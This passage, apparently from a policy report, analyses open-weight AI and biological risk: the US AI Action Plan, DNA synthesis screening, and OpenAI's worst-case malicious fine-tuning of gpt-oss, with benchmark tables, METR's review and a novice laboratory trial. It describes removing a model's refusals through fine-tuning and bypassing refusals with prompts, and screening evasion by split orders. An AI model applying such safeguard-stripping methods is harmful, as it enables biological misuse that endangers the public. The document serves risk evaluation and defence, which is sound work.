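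Among biosecurity specialists, the Johns Hopkins center praised the screening requirement and CAISI's evaluations, both of which it had recommended. It advised CAISI to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic, because running dozens of expensive tests for lesser dangers, as the leading companies were doing, would be hard to sustain.

Hopkins was more cautious about open models. The models small businesses adopt probably do not contain dangerous biological knowledge, but anyone can retrain an open model on dangerous data if the data is public. Hopkins therefore wanted CAISI to set standards for hazardous biological datasets before any push to adopt open-weight biological models. The guide also proposes export controls on the weights of a narrow class of biological models, those trained on certain data or capable of helping to create pathogens with pandemic potential.

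This is much closer to a limiting principle than anything in the plan, since it names a kind of model and a reason to restrict it. But it would not settle whether a developer could release such a model openly. The Diffusion Rule had exempted published weights, and a new export control with the same exemption would still let the developer post the model online.

### Controlling DNA instead of models

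One defense of the plan is that its positions on open models and biological weapons are consistent, because it controls physical materials and leaves information alone. No American rule can take back weights that are already public, but a supplier can check orders for the DNA that a person would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The check works the same way whether the buyer learned from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook, and it does not require developers to remove biology from models that vaccine researchers use. In 2024, NTIA had listed controls on materials as an alternative to controls on weights.

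Ball's 2025 interview supports this reading. He said the government could not fundamentally stop someone who set out to make an open model for bioweapons, and that gaining the power to do so would mean "massive government intrusion into private life". He preferred to make responsible development cheap and easy enough that most developers would choose it, and to deal with the rest through intelligence work, DNA screening and disease surveillance. He had worked on updating the federal screening framework.

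Screening also has unusually broad support. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from the Foundation for American Innovation, has signatories including Ball, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people from the open-model community such as Nathan Lambert and Aviya Skowron, EleutherAI's head of policy. It argues that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". That is why such a wide range of people could sign it, but it also means their signatures don't show that they agree on whether screening makes limits on models unnecessary.

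The main objection is that screening was too narrow and too slow to be relied on this heavily. The requirement covers institutions with federal research funding, so it does not apply to a private company or an individual using their own money. Hopkins expected the government's revised framework by August 1, 2025. The government issued its national policy on November 5, 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not be fully in force until October 2027, more than two years after the plan. American developers published several capable open-weight models in the meantime. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the new system workable for federally funded science and looks to Congress to cover the rest.

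Three scientists whom 王 cites disagree more about how large the policy's gaps are than about its value. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but warns that buyers could still evade it by splitting orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories and that people can alter DNA without ordering a whole sequence.

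Gronvall also worries that the policy applies only inside the United States. Hopkins (2026) partly answers this in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. That would take time. The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if it meets these goals, some suppliers will not screen, and an attacker needs only one. Sentinel Bio's strategy therefore also aims to keep attackers from learning which suppliers those are.

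Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* concludes that effective screening is not on track to be in place before high-risk models are widely available. DNA screening also does not address chemical weapons, which the plan lists among the risks of frontier models. The drafters evidently did not think screening was enough even for biology, because they included model evaluations in the same passage. The plan makes more sense as a layered defense that combines controls on DNA with controls on models.

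### A missing layer

Ball described such a defense to 80,000 Hours. The first layer is safeguards on the models, including monitoring how people use them and contacting law enforcement quickly. The second is checks on DNA orders and customers. If both fail, the remaining defenses are disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and rapid vaccine production. Ball said government officials looked for "a series of 95% solutions", because no single measure works every time.

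Open release, however, removes much of the first layer. In an invented example, if three layers each independently stopped 95% of attempts, one attempt in 8,000 would get through. Without the first layer, one in 400 would, a twentyfold increase. The real increase could be smaller, since some safeguards survive in open models and those in closed models also fail. It could also be larger if the same model helps a person get around DNA screening. Because the plan relies on layers, it should explain when it is acceptable to give one up, but it does not.

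The plan's comparison with foreign adversaries has a similar weakness. Testing American models gives a preview of what adversaries will have only if they get it later. When an American company publishes a frontier model's weights, adversaries can download the model the same day.

Biological models show the problem more clearly, because many developers publish them without first offering a closed version for officials to study. Hopkins wrote that the largest at the time was Evo 2, released in February 2025, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained with 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than 20 times the threshold at which Biden's order had required reports on such models, but the order was no longer in force by then. Hopkins thought a very small number of biological models deserved the same evaluations as frontier systems. The Action Plan does not mention biological models in its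 passages on risk. It proposes a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models, and Hopkins wanted that program to consider excluding or securing data on possible pandemic pathogens.

Later reports address the link between open models and biological weapons that is missing from the Action Plan. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for infrastructure to evaluate frontier, open-weight and specialized biological models "before deployment", and for screening of DNA suppliers. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, open models outside corporate safety systems can weaken the remaining physical barriers to misuse, and the United States has no comprehensive federal system that requires review before release.

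A defender of the plan can answer that it deliberately leaves release decisions to developers, who know their models best and have a reason to be careful because courts might hold them liable for a disaster. Ball thought an AI company could quite possibly be liable if someone used its model to cause a pandemic, depending on how much care the company took and what help was available elsewhere. That last factor resembles marginal risk, so a court might apply a similar test even though officials had not written one.

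Ball also identified the weakness of this answer, which is that damages from a pandemic could far exceed everything a company owns, and a company that would be bankrupt in any case has little financial reason to reduce the risk further. Liability also comes after the harm. The limit to executive action does not explain the omission either. The plan contains many voluntary measures, and without any new law the drafters could have asked developers to offer CAISI a model before publishing its weights.

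### Measuring first and deciding later

The remaining possibility is that the drafters chose to gather evidence before setting limits. Much of the plan is about measurement, including proposals for agencies to develop the science of evaluation, build places to test AI systems and meet with researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. Ball told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning early rules are hard to undo and might lock in a bad outcome. Using open source as his example, he said that restrictions might concentrate power in a few companies, or open source might turn out to be "actually terrible", and that nobody yet knew enough to say. He accepted small steps in the meantime, and saw biosecurity as one of the areas where the government should act early.

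The evidence in July 2025 favored waiting, because any threshold for uplift that officials wrote that month would have been largely a guess. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was still under way when the plan came out, and even its results could not rule out a moderate effect.

But if officials postpone a decision about open models, it can apply only to models that developers have not yet published, whereas they can still apply a late decision to an existing closed model. NTIA's 2024 plan had tried to deal with this by having officials set thresholds for action in advance. The Action Plan kept that plan's measurement but dropped its thresholds.

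In the 2026 interview, Ball recalled predicting that models would have frightening cyber abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, and frightening biological abilities probably soon after. He said the plan was "relatively silent" on AI governance partly because the administration accepted only a narrow range of opinion, and partly because he thought many of the answers should come from Congress. With hindsight, he would have included more on what to do when "things will get scary". He also thought the plan read more like three dozen separate objectives than a single strategy.

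These remarks are evidence against reading the three passages as a complete design. Ball's caution about early rules was sincere and well argued, so leaving decisions for later was probably partly deliberate. But the plan lacks the second half of that approach, and Ball, its main writer, has come close to conceding this. He had also become less optimistic about open models by 2026. He was about to join OpenAI and called himself a "spiritual supporter" of open source, but he thought the national security realities for open language models were "pretty rough" in the near to medium term.

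CAISI went on to evaluate open-weight models, starting with DeepSeek's in September 2025. By then OpenAI had published gpt-oss. With no federal threshold to apply, the company had to decide for itself how much biological risk was acceptable and how to test for it.

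## OpenAI's worst-case biological test of gpt-oss, August 2025

On August 5, 2025, thirteen days after the AI Action Plan, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller needs 16 gigabytes. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to learn how much biological help someone could get from it, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the safety results and the decision to release, and the paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI covers the method in more detail.

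### Why testing the released model is not enough

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates measure only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

One of OpenAI's own results shows that testing only the released version of a model can miss knowledge the model already has. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of written questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing, it scored 62.5%, about three times the score of human experts.

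Refusals distort the scores of closed models too. In later tests, SecureBio had to correct for them because two leading closed models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology benchmarks. But the developer of a closed model can keep its refusals in place, so a score that includes them still partly reflects what ordinary users will get. For an open model, such a score is a poor guide to what an attacker will get, because the attacker can remove the refusals.

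OpenAI had already taken this position in its comment for NTIA's 2024 study, which OpenAI quotes in the model card. The company wrote that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". It now applied that standard to itself and asked two questions:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High capability in biology, OpenAI's threshold of meaningful help to novices?
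2. Would releasing the model significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

The first question is about absolute risk and the second is about marginal risk. In July 2025 OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed that this attacker could not train a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch, since someone who could would gain little from the release of OpenAI's weights.

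The difference between modifying such a model and building one is probably more in expertise than in cost. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. This estimate excludes the data, failed experiments and experienced staff, which are harder for an attacker to obtain than chips.

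The assumed attacker also differs from the novice in the definition of High capability. A skilled group could modify the model once and share the result with people who know very little biology, a risk NTIA raised in 2024. Even without an attacker, fine-tuning a model for ordinary science could increase its biological ability.

To estimate the worst case, OpenAI used its most effective training methods, which few attackers could match. Some of the training data also took more expertise to put together than a novice would have. The estimate should therefore be higher than what most attackers would achieve. OpenAI published only an outline of the process and did not release the modified models.

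### Two kinds of malicious fine-tuning

OpenAI's first kind of fine-tuning removed refusals through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, held up. An attacker could therefore get a compliant model without giving up capability.

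The other kind of training aimed to add biological ability. OpenAI trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. It also trained the model on specialized biology tasks, and created more training material for finding mistakes in step-by-step laboratory procedures because the model was furthest behind human experts at that skill in early experiments. The final version had no refusals, could browse the web and had received the extra biology training.

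OpenAI compared this version with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune these models, but it used prompts that get around refusals. OpenAI also compared it with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful question into harmless ones.

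Another reason for the comparison with o3 was that OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 should therefore also be below High capability.

### The biology benchmarks

The main comparison used four benchmarks, all of them proxies for the knowledge and skills an attacker would need.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Form | Expert baseline |
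|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding and fixing a serious error in a published laboratory protocol | 108 short-answer questions | 54% |
| Gryphon Free Response | Knowledge and planning across five stages of creating a biological threat | Long written answers | About 20% |
| Tacit Knowledge | Obscure facts and troubleshooting skills that people usually learn from colleagues or in the laboratory | Multiple choice | 80% |
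| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing realistic mistakes in protocols that are not available online | Short answers on 52 protocols | 36.4% |

The research organization FutureHouse created ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI removed the answer options, which makes the questions harder and more realistic. Each question describes a protocol containing an error and the result a scientist would see after following it. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure.

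OpenAI wrote Gryphon Free Response with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. Another AI model grades the answers against a detailed rubric, and a biosecurity expert checked the grading. Gryphon Scientific also helped write the Tacit Knowledge questions. Some of these require tracking down the scientists behind a paper or knowing people in the field, and others are hard for anyone who has not tried the procedure. A multiple-choice test can show whether a model recognizes the right answer, but not whether it could guide a beginner through the work.

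For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, they changed at least several of its steps. For each protocol, they wrote three questions describing a mistake in carrying it out and the failed result. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52. Twelve other scientists with doctorates answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. This design addresses a weakness of ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols that a model might have seen in training. When models could browse during ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocked certain websites and checked for cheating.

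The expert baselines do not all measure the same thing. On Tacit Knowledge, 80% is the score for the answers experts chose most often, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63%. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is an 80th-percentile score. The two documents disagree about ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the 80th percentile, while OpenAI calls it the consensus baseline in the model card and adds that the median score of the 19 scientists was 42%.

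ProtocolQA was especially important to the outcome. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations, with experts still ahead only on ProtocolQA.

### What the fine-tuned model could do

The scores below are percentages from the paper by Wallace and colleagues. Rows two through four each add something to the row above.

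| Model | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench | Gryphon Free Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with its safeguards | 26.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusals removed | 22.5 | 23.7 | 62.5 |
| Browsing added | 25.6 | 24.6 | 66.9 |
| Extra biology training added | 28.2 | 25.7 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 22.1 | 16.7 | 76.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 72.0 |
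| Expert baseline | 54 | 36.4 | About 20 |

On Tacit Knowledge, the fully fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 and about the same as Kimi K2. No model reached the consensus score of 80%, but according to OpenAI, all of them beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%.

Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), while the model card uses the release version, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. This may be why o3 ranks first on Tacit Knowledge in the model card, while gpt-oss leads by one point in the paper, a difference too small to matter.

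Removing refusals produced most of the attacker's gains. That step alone raised the score on Gryphon Free Response by 62.5 points, while browsing and biology training together added another 9. The final model scored only 1.7 points higher than the original on ProtocolQA, or about two of the 108 questions, and 2.7 points higher on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI also asked several copies of the model the same question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve scores on the Tacit Knowledge questions.

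These small gains are reassuring about well-funded attackers, since even OpenAI's training methods added little to the model's skill at troubleshooting. But if that expensive training adds little, a much less capable attacker can get most of the model's capability just by removing its refusals.

The fine-tuned model scored 71.5% on Gryphon Free Response, a test of written answers, which is more than three times the expert baseline. On ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting, it scored about half the 54% baseline and well below the median expert. All three rival open models also scored at least three times the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response, so by August 2025 that benchmark could no longer distinguish a model that might be dangerous from those already available. The case that gpt-oss was below High capability therefore depended mostly on its weakness at troubleshooting.

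The comparison with o3 follows the same pattern. The fine-tuned model scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 below it on TroubleshootingBench, but nearly matched it on the two tests of knowledge. Whether this gap would have stopped a novice depends on how much troubleshooting help a novice needs, and biosecurity specialists still disagree about that. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer is consistent with OpenAI's judgment but was too small to confirm it.

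Among open models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was the strongest overall. It was 4.4 points ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, and statistically indistinguishable from all three rivals on Gryphon Free Response. On TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI designed to be the hardest benchmark to pass from memory, it led the best rival by 7.3 points, and even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than the rivals. OpenAI's statement that another open model came close on "most" evaluations is accurate, with TroubleshootingBench as the exception.

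Some of that lead may come from how OpenAI set up the comparison. It tested the rival models without browsing or malicious fine-tuning, so an attacker could presumably have improved them too, as the company acknowledges. But on TroubleshootingBench, the original gpt-oss led without either one.

OpenAI applied the same approach to cybersecurity. A version of gpt-oss trained on hacking competitions scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High capability in cybersecurity too.

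### SecureBio's outside tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio on four automated tests that were separate from its own benchmarks:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used only the 101 questions that do not need them.
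- World-Class Biology has 70 open questions on niche topics that only a few specialists could answer.

The first three tests use questions with several correct options, and the model must select all of them, so guessing helps much less than in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average across the four tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

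SecureBio's wider assessment was somewhat more favorable to OpenAI's case. It included long design problems, agentic tasks, and attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The two findings are compatible, because a model can match o3 on short questions and still be less dependable on long tasks. Long tasks are probably closer to what a novice would need, so the wider assessment deserves more weight, although outsiders can't check its judgment as easily as an average score.

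Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss only on its own benchmarks. The model card also includes an older set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, some of which involve images. All the models beat the average human score of 40%, and o3 did best. OpenAI points out that a text-only model, such as gpt-oss, is less useful for laboratory problems that depend on seeing something. However, an attacker could use a different model to describe an image.

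These scores are more than a year old, as is the choice of o3 to represent a leading closed model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that a later OpenAI model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about 10 points higher than the leading model in the evidence review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, though the question sets may differ.

### Halving the biology data

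OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned. It reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous CBRN material from the training data, especially material relevant to biosecurity, and reduced several biology datasets by about half.

To test whether halving the biology data had weakened gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about equally well on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not reduced the biology data for o4-mini in the same way. The team trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and ran both models on biology tests. The two scored similarly, which suggests that halving the data had not weakened gpt-oss.

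OpenAI's researchers concluded from this that filtering was not an easy way to make the model safer, but also that an attacker might gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology. The second conclusion is more tentative because the team did not test it by adding the data back.

The result is good evidence against relying on a modest reduction in biology data, but weak evidence about careful filtering. Halving the data on a subject is very different from removing its dangerous parts. Scientific facts tend to appear in many documents, so a model that sees half of them will probably still learn most of the facts. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the hazardous-material filters, and o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in other relevant ways. The result therefore does not clearly contradict the work that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, in which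 removing harmful examples before training made a model much harder to misuse.

### The argument for release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability even after fine-tuning. The paper and the model card together support the following argument for release:

1. OpenAI should not publish the weights of a model that a capable attacker could bring to High capability.
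2. OpenAI's own malicious fine-tuning is a reasonable estimate of what such an attacker could achieve.
3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High capability.
4. An attacker therefore could not bring gpt-oss to High capability.
5. On most biology benchmarks, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.
6. Releasing gpt-oss would therefore not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.
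7. The added biological risk was small enough for OpenAI to release the model.

OpenAI does not state the opening premise in these words. It follows from the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires a High capability model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and from the decision to judge gpt-oss by its fine-tuned version. This rule allows a closed model to be released with monitoring and filters, but it is much stricter for an open model because an attacker can remove most of the safeguards that would satisfy it.

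This is close to a limiting principle and more specific than anything in the Action Plan. It specifies an ability (meaningful help to novices), a version of the model to test (the most dangerous one a well-funded attacker could produce) and a time for the test (before release). But it was one company's rule for its own models. It also did not use a published score as the cutoff, since OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgment based on threat models and available safeguards as well as test results.

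Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave the marginal comparison more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after publishing weights. But being unable to correct a mistake could instead be a reason to put more weight on whether the model is dangerous in absolute terms, whatever competitors have published. NTIA had warned against relying only on comparisons with what competitors have published, and OpenAI's argument avoids this by also including an absolute test.

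OpenAI at first mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working on the comparison, and OpenAI cites their performance as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. In the published scores, neither model beat R1-0528 on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench. The two models strengthened OpenAI's case on the knowledge tests, where Qwen3 scored highest on Gryphon Free Response and Kimi K2 matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge.

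Two Chinese companies had published new models, which lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without requiring any change to it, because its release now added less to what was already available. A developer that relied only on comparison with available models would let its least cautious competitor decide how much risk was acceptable.

OpenAI also changed its description of what the tests established. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from release was "limited". This is a larger claim, because the tests measured what the model could answer, not the harm people would do with it.

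Wallace and colleagues did not expect the argument to hold for long. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. They did not say that OpenAI would then stop publishing weights. They called for training methods that prevent users from fine-tuning a model toward certain tasks, and for more investment in making society resilient to biological threats.

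## What reviewers said of the test and what it could not show

OpenAI invited outside criticism of its worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss. One of the reviewers, METR, later published an account of what it had recommended and how OpenAI responded. This account is the most detailed public check on the method. OpenAI limited the recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or draw out more of the model's ability, and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. METR did not assess the model as a whole or advise on whether to release it.

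The reviewers received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI took their recommendations into account in those experiments.

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it made one material edit and did not change its conclusions. Its discussion of OpenAI's risk thresholds had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential, asked METR to remove the reference. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to the thresholds, but they don't know what the differences were.

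### Seventeen recommendations and an unpublished threshold

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as adopted, apparently because OpenAI only partly met one of the nine. OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations for drawing out more capability, but only two of the six for additional tests.

Six of the 17 were urgent, and OpenAI fully met five of those. As part of these changes, OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, because it had overestimated what models could do, and then reran every model. It also added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, reported how much of the model's failure came from refusals, and specified the kind of attacker it had in mind.

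OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, for clear criteria for High capability. It explained why it used ProtocolQA, but it did not say which expert baselines a model would have to beat, or why. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

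This gap affects the central argument for release, which is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and o3 was below High capability. Outsiders can check the first claim against published scores, but they have to trust OpenAI on the second, and o3 was close to the threshold. Of the original four biology tests, experts still beat o3 only on ProtocolQA, though they also beat it on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later. If High capability means beating experts on every test, o3 fell short, but if it means beating them on most tests, o3 had reached it, and a slightly weaker model might have too.

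OpenAI says in its defense that it makes a holistic judgment. Fixed cutoffs do have drawbacks, and METR accepts that published thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new benchmarks. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any tests. That would leave room for judgment while preventing a company from changing its thresholds after seeing the results.

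### Limits that OpenAI acknowledged

Wallace and colleagues list many weaknesses of their own. Some made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, and others made it look safer.

The comparison with rival open models probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune every rival, but it replied that most differences in setup favored gpt-oss, so a rival that still matched it must be at least as capable. This is a good answer on marginal risk, because gpt-oss would have appeared to add less if OpenAI had fine-tuned the rivals too. But it does not address absolute risk, because it leaves open how close a fine-tuned DeepSeek or Qwen model already was to High capability.

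The small training sets pushed the result the other way, toward understating the risk. Experts have to select data on rare skills by hand, and Wallace and colleagues describe the dataset they gathered from public, internal and AI-generated sources as relatively small and incomplete. They gave the model only basic tools and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training, which they concede might have produced further gains. Assembling even this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which counts in OpenAI's favor. But the result is best read as a lower bound on the worst case, since a better attack could only raise it.

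Sampling error matters as well. The paper reports that some margins of error are several percentage points wide. By a rough calculation, a score of 28% on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, has a margin of between 8 and 9 points on either side. The fine-tuned gpt-oss's 4.4-point lead over DeepSeek's model on that test could easily be chance. Its 11-point gap below o3 is more convincing, though still not large for a test of that length.

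Another limit is that OpenAI left out groups able to build such a model themselves, because they would gain little from gpt-oss. But METR points out that a better-resourced group could still matter. A biology start-up with no wish to hurt anyone could heavily retrain the model for its own purposes and publish the new weights, which people who do want to cause harm could then download.

Finally, most of the benchmarks use harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. OpenAI replies that they measure the steps most likely to hold an attacker back. It would take laboratory experiments to show how well a model's score on those steps predicts what a person can do with its help.

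### From benchmark scores to the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial that compared novices working with and without AI models. They chose the models by scores on benchmarks that included ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, and o3 was among the models available. The trial therefore comes close to testing whether the kind of score OpenAI relied on predicts practical success.

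The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The novices worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had objectives but no instruction or protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Only four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the internet-only group completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the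 22 intermediate steps tracked.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and these results. First, experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. Second, participants left much of the models' ability unused; four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

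In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. Because completion rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate, which suggested a modest benefit, is more informative than the headline result, but the researchers produced it after the fact.

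The trial is consistent with OpenAI's judgment of o3, but the researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and they cite OpenAI's test as an example of such an estimate. The participants were beginners at both prompting and biology. However, they did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The study was largely but not fully independent. One of its two senior authors works at METR, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

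### How small steps add up

Even a perfect measurement of marginal risk would have a weakness when many developers rely on it in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test of dangerous biological ability runs from 0 to 100, that the best open model scores 30, and that specialists agree a model becomes too dangerous to publish at 55. Each developer publishes a new model if it scores no more than 4 points above the best open model. Ten successive releases, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, would all meet this rule, but the final model would score 60.

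All ten releases pass. The eighth scores 54, the ninth 57 and the tenth 60. The ninth crosses the line, although it adds no more than the first did, and its developer can truthfully say it is barely better than what anyone can already download.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach High capability "even without any clear step change improvements", so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's procedure also assessed absolute risk, which would have stopped the ninth release in the example, but a developer that assessed only marginal risk would have no reason to stop.

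One possible fix is to compare every release with a baseline from a fixed date instead of with the latest rival. If developers in the example allowed a total rise of 10 points from the original 30, the fourth release, at 42, would fail. But its developer could fairly object that a model scoring 39 is already public and that withholding one that scores 3 points higher protects almost no one. An absolute threshold avoids the argument about dates, but only if people know where it is. A 3-point step is also hard to measure, because it is well within the sampling error of a test like ProtocolQA.

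### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

This would matter less if developers could publish models that stayed safe after fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month as gpt-oss, reported the most encouraging result until then. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about hazardous biology.

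The researchers filtered the training data using a list of keywords. The strict version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. On questions about biology related to weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance in the harder of two formats, and the researchers found no loss of general ability.

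The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also weakened those safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

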